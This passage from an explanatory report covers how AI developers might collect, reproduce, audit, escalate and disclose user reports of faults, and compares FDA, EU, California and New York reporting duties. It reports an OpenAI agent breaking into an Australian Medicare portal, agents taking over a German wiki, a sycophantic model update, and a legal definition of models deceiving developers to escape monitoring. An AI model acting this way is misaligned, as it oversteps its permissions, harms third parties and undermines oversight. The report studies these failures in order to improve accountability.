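An employee opens the woman's conversation and sees that the chatbot did write "two hours". This confirms the error, so the developer can accept her report even if nobody can reproduce it. Reproducing the error is still useful for finding out how often it occurs and why.

To reproduce a reported error, an engineer needs the same model version, system prompt, settings and earlier messages, and if possible the same type of server. A test on today's version is poor evidence about last week's answer. Developers should keep old versions available for testing, because they may have replaced the version that gave the answer, and users often can't tell which one it was.

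One attempt isn't enough either. If the wrong answer appears in 5% of runs, a single run will miss it 95% of the time. The chance of seeing it at least once in 59 independent runs is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

The record should state how many times someone tried to reproduce the error. "Could not reproduce in 59 runs on the same version" is useful evidence, but without the count, "could not reproduce" may mean that someone tried only once.

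### Pooling reports from every channel

The woman used the form, but a pharmacist may have emailed support about the same error, and someone else may have posted about it on Reddit. If three teams handle these channels, each team sees only one complaint. The developer should put all three complaints in one database and record the date, version and symptom in the same way for each. Complaints from business customers and the developer's staff belong there too.

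Dai and colleagues propose a system of this kind, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People report specific experiences with a particular AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the AI behaves, and certain patterns trigger action. Flaw disclosure programs typically deal with each report separately, so they may collect reports without combining them or acting on patterns.

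Dai and colleagues compare two US government systems to show why the other parts matter. In one, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must respond. Researchers have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from them. In the other system, regulators monitor vaccine reports for patterns and have found several side effects that way.

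An AI developer could decide in advance that if three people report within a month that its model gave wrong dosing times, it will test the model's answers on 200 common medicines. For a more formal trigger, it could use statistical tests such as those Dai and colleagues ran on past vaccine reports.

A developer should count the people who send reports as well as the reports. In the study of AI scribes, only 55 of the 470 doctors left written comments, and one of them wrote 151. A group of 67 comments about sleep medicine seems to come from a single specialist. The specialist may have been right every time, but the size of the group doesn't show that the product was especially bad at sleep medicine. The other 415 doctors may have corrected errors without reporting them, so their silence doesn't mean they were satisfied.

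As far as Dai and colleagues know, no AI product in mainstream use has a full system of this kind. Partial versions have had mixed results. Mozilla gathered reports from YouTube users through a browser extension and found that the site's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. A tool that pooled rideshare drivers' pay records helped drivers organize and influenced legislation.

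### Spam and privacy

Any open channel will attract false reports. Dai and colleagues warn of "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a site with complaints, and of people who try to game the system. A developer can limit how many reports one account sends and link near-identical ones, while still counting how many people sent them. The best defense is to compare an attached conversation with the company's own records, because an invented conversation won't match. If there is no record, for example because the user deleted the conversation, staff can lower the report's confidence score without discarding it.

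Letting other users vote on which reports are valid is riskier. Deng and colleagues asked 84 online workers to assess the students' reports, and on average about 80% of them understood why the reporter found the images harmful. But most of the workers didn't understand a few reports that every researcher did. The researchers suspect these came from students in minority groups with few members among the workers. Votes can help staff find unclear reports, but staff shouldn't close a report because of a vote.

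Privacy is harder to protect, because the details that help an investigator can also identify the user. The woman's conversation might mention her illness or her employer. She should be able to choose which messages to share, see who may read them and for how long, and still report the problem if she shares none. Her husband can describe what happened to her, but he shouldn't be able to let the developer read her conversations. NASA's practice of destroying the original report protects privacy well, but it prevents anyone from checking the original later. An AI developer could instead delete names early and keep the technical details until it has fixed the fault.

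### Rechecking closed reports

Even with these steps, staff will close some reports that are right, and the people who closed them won't know. A random sample can show roughly how often this happens. Suppose that staff close 10,000 reports a month as mistaken and a second team examines 300 of them. If it finds six real faults, then:

estimated wrong dismissals = (6 ÷ 300) × 10,000 = 200 a month

With a sample of this size, the true number could plausibly be from about 90 to 430. If the team found no real faults in the sample, there could still be as many as 100 overall.

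If only 1% of closed reports concern medicines, the sample will contain about three of them, so dangerous topics need a larger sample of their own. The second team should also review some accepted reports, without knowing which reports were accepted. This keeps reviewers from assuming that every report was dismissed, and it lets the developer estimate how many were wrongly accepted. The reviewers need logs or expertise that the first reader lacked, or they may repeat the same mistake.

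The sampling theory is well established, but there seems to be no published trial of such audits on complaints about AI. NASA's checks on how analysts categorize aviation reports are only a loose parallel, because they look for coding errors, not wrongly dismissed reports. The audit would still give a developer its only estimate of the base rate that is not lowered by its own wrong dismissals.

### Replying with reasons

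The woman should hear back from a person who has read her report. A useful reply might tell her that the company found the wrong answer in its records, that engineers reproduced it in 11 of 200 runs, and that the chatbot will direct people to the leaflet until engineers fix the fault. If staff think she is mistaken, they should explain what they checked and how she can ask someone else to look again. The Royal Commission similarly recommended that people affected by automated government decisions have "a clear path" to a review.

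A reply can also improve the evidence. NASA's analysts sometimes call a reporter to clarify a detail, and a developer's staff could ask the woman which strength of tablet she took. Better replies may also lead to more reports. This is untested but plausible, since some patients in the Japanese hospital study didn't report problems because they expected nothing to improve. Someone who reported anonymously could use the receipt number to look up the outcome.

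## Who should act on a serious report, and who must be told?

Suppose engineers have seen the chatbot give the wrong interval between painkiller doses in 11 of 200 runs. At that rate, if 4,000 people a week ask about that medicine, about 220 of them will get the same dangerous answer. Somebody has to decide whether to restrict the chatbot and whether to warn the people who have already asked, and the engineer who reproduced the fault probably can't do either.

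### Who can stop the product

It helps to assign these duties before a report arrives. A developer could require that the on-call safety manager be told within an hour whenever staff confirm that the system gave an answer that could poison someone. The engineer who reports the error then doesn't have to persuade anyone that it is important, and managers can't easily raise the threshold once they learn what a repair would cost. Most of the objections to Robodebt reached officials after the government had already counted the savings.

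The rule should name a person who can act without asking permission. Seniority isn't enough, as Taylor learned when she emailed the head of her department about Robodebt. The named person's pay and targets shouldn't depend on the product's launch date or its number of users. The person also needs options short of withdrawing the whole model, since millions of people may rely on it. For the painkiller, the person might bring back the previous version or make the chatbot refer people to the leaflet.

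Deadlines matter because the fault usually stays in place while people deliberate. The Australian government, for example, kept averaging incomes for 15 months after a department received draft advice on whether this was lawful. A developer could make the cautious step automatic, so that the chatbot stops giving dosing intervals if nobody decides within 24 hours. The manager could lift the restriction, but would have to write down why.

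Investigators shouldn't answer to the product's manager, who may have approved the faulty version. Hiring outsiders doesn't solve this if the company can dismiss them, as the Post Office did with Second Sight. The developer should also record who closed a serious report and why, and let the person who made the report appeal to someone outside the team. Without that record, whoever hears the appeal has little to review.

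These arrangements are inferences from past failures, and no published trial seems to have tested them at an AI company. They would also cause some needless restrictions, so reviewers should check decisions to restrict a product as well as decisions to close a report.

### OpenAI's promise to block launches

After releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease, OpenAI committed in May 2025 to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for problems such as invented facts and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release.

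The promise covers launches, though, and most users' complaints are about a model that is already out. OpenAI did not specify how strong a concern must be to block a launch, who decides, or whether testers can appeal if managers overrule them. It also did not promise to announce blocked launches. The public might notice only a later release date, so outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has ever held back a model because of testers' concerns. It could publish how many concerns testers raise each year, how many delay a launch, and how many it overrules.

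### What the law requires

Under American rules, a medical device manufacturer must review every written, electronic or oral complaint that alleges a deficiency in its device, and record its reasons if it decides not to investigate. It must tell the FDA if the information reasonably suggests that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. A patient's phone call can therefore start the process even if the manufacturer doubts her, and a malfunction may have to be reported even if it hurt no one. Hospitals are now required to report as well.

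The laws written for AI mostly wait for something worse:

| Duty | What triggers it | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | A possible link to a death or serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause one | 30 days, or 5 working days if the danger needs urgent action | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the worst infrastructure failures | Delayed, for most systems until December 2027 |
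| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay", which a code of practice puts at 2 to 15 days | In force |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same kind of incident as in California | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

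The EU's high-risk category includes AI that employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess borrowers. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. This definition excludes near misses. A user's complaint can alert the company, but its duty to report begins only when it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU lawmakers provisionally agreed to one in May 2026.

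Since August 2025, the duty for general-purpose models has applied to those the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". The code of practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognized way to comply. It covers serious harm to mental as well as physical health, and developers who follow it are expected to consider making it easier for users to report incidents. An account like Brooks's could therefore lead to an official report in Europe if the developer accepted that the harm was serious and that its model was involved.

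SB 53 mainly concerns the largest developers, which Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* describes as companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. A critical safety incident can be a death or injury that results from losing control of a model or from tampering with it. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for catastrophic risk at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

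Members of the public can report such incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the report has to include:

- the date
- a short description
- the reasons the event qualifies
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model

A father whose son had been hurt could describe what happened, but he would struggle with the legal definition and could hardly know what the company did internally. LawAI adds that the consequences of a report are unclear.

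New York's law, as amended, closely follows California's, so it will probably leave out the same cases. A complaint can alert the developer to an incident, but no one has to report it unless the harm meets the law's definition.

If the painkiller had put the woman in the hospital, almost none of these duties would have applied. A general chatbot is usually neither a medical device nor a high-risk system, and a wrong answer isn't a loss of control. The one possible exception is the European duty for general-purpose models, which might have covered her if she had been in Europe. For most personal harm, the only rules that apply are the developer's own rules for escalation.

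### What happened after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. It tried another government agency first and failed. On the Medicare site, it found a way to make the server run its commands without a password, then read program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

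The affected party here was Services Australia, the agency that used to run Robodebt under another name. Emails that the government tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, show how slowly the news traveled:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
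| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| September 24 | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

Nearly two thirds of OpenAI's delay passed before its security team recorded the breach, which it found in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". With a 15-day deadline running from August 12, the email would have gone out only two weeks earlier. A law could shorten the rest of the delay only by requiring developers to monitor their agents as the agents work, or at least to check the records promptly afterward.

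The way OpenAI gave notice also caused delay. It emailed an address where the public can send security tips, and the message sat there for almost 36 hours. A phone call to a named security officer would probably have been faster. When a journalist asked whether the delay or the manner was unacceptable, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replied, "It was both" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported that OpenAI apologized and conceded that it should have notified the government more promptly. But Services Australia received a specific, correct report from the company whose agent had done the damage, and still took five days to confirm it and nine to tell the prime minister's office.

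The harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had reached only aggregated statistics. The breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident in California, because nobody died or was injured and the agent got around Australia's defenses, not OpenAI's monitoring. Even if it had counted, OpenAI would have had to tell California, not Australia. State officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but the list does not include foreign governments.

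Reporting a wrong dose to a regulator also doesn't warn the ordinary users who received that answer. The developer could search its records automatically for the answer and message those users, without staff reading any conversations. If anyone has been hurt, the message should say so. AECL didn't mention that someone had been hurt when it asked hospitals to check the Therac-25's turntable, which made the request easy to take lightly.

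Other developers may also need to know, because one flaw can affect many companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found that 8 of the 12 reporting systems they compared shared information with other organizations. OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content, the one an ordinary user would be most likely to fill in, was among the four that did not.

### Would mandatory reporting do more harm than good?

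A duty to report could overwhelm regulators with reports. Medical device reports rose about sevenfold after the 1984 rule. The FDA later let some manufacturers summarize routine problems, which saved work but kept millions of reports out of its public database until 2019.

The number of reports a regulator must handle depends on the threshold for forwarding complaints. If ChatGPT's users sent 90,000 complaints a week and OpenAI forwarded them all, a regulator would receive about 4.7 million a year. If one in 1,000 described serious harm (an invented share) and OpenAI forwarded only those, it would receive about 4,700, roughly a quarter of what the FDA was handling in the 1980s. Developers could report the rest as monthly totals for each type of problem. California has set its threshold so high that it is more likely to receive too few reports than too many.

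A more serious worry is that a duty to report could make people less candid. An engineer may avoid writing "this could have hurt someone" if that sentence starts a legal deadline. A company that must report only once it concludes that an incident occurred also has a reason to delay that conclusion. The device rules reduce this problem by basing the duty on what the information reasonably suggests, but most of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report in the 1980s still didn't.

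NASA's experience with pilots suggests that protection makes people more willing to report. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the review Australia commissioned after the Medicare breach recommended exploring protections for AI developers who disclose incidents, including near misses, and considering mandatory reporting with a deadline. The two could work together, because a company can be required to report and still have some assurance about how officials will use the information. Australia already has something similar for cyberattacks. Its 2024 law (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) created a review board, with provisions on the board's independence and on whether information that companies give it is admissible as evidence.

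California keeps serious reports confidential to protect candor. The public can't obtain them through records requests, and even the versions that legislators see may leave out what a company calls trade secrets, CalMatters (2025) reported. Starting in 2027, the state will publish a summary, but it won't name the models, according to LAist, so a user who had reported a dangerous answer couldn't use it to find out whether others had reported the same model. The state could keep the engineers' analysis confidential and still publish the product, the date, the type of harm and what the developer did about it.

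Companies also fear that reports will invite lawsuits. Under FDA rules, a report is not an admission that a device caused an injury, but a lawyer can still use the facts in it to find a case. Some of those lawsuits are justified, and people can't seek compensation for a harm they don't know about. Hiding faults can also be expensive. Robodebt's second settlement, which followed the release of government documents, was more than four times the first. We can't tell whether disclosure is cheaper on average, because nobody can count the faults that companies have kept hidden.

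AI incident filings can't settle these arguments yet, because California has not published its first summary. The record of voluntary disclosure is not encouraging, though. OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki until Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported that OpenAI then said such incidents needed more transparency.

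### Where a user can appeal

An internal ombudsman, a reviewer who works for the company but outside the product team, can act fastest because she understands the product and can read the logs the same day. But the company pays her and can replace her, so she is best suited to catching honest mistakes. She would be much less useful against an organization determined to defend its system, as the Post Office was.

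A public ombudsman is independent but still relies on the information the organization provides, as Australia's did when it investigated Robodebt. An outside reviewer therefore needs the power to demand records and enough expertise to question them.

Regulators can have both, if the law provides them. Australia plans an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that don't rapidly report incidents or allow independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The legislation is not due until 2027, and the Australian Computer Society has asked where the government will find qualified people. In the United States, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that its conduct showed the need for mandatory independent audits. Audits might find faults that nobody has reported, but an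 auditor doesn't normally decide whether one user's complaint was right.

Courts have the strongest powers to force disclosure and award compensation. They are also slow and expensive, as the subpostmasters found, and they may defer to the organization, as the Dutch courts did. A user who got a single bad answer and has no lawyer is unlikely to go to court.

These routes work better when users can pursue them at the same time. A user shouldn't have to wait for the company's ombudsman to finish before she can write to a regulator, because the company could then hold up her complaint by delaying its reply. When a review through any route finds that the developer wrongly dismissed a report, the developer should have to reopen every similar one. Otherwise it could correct only the cases of people who appealed, as the Australian department did with Robodebt.
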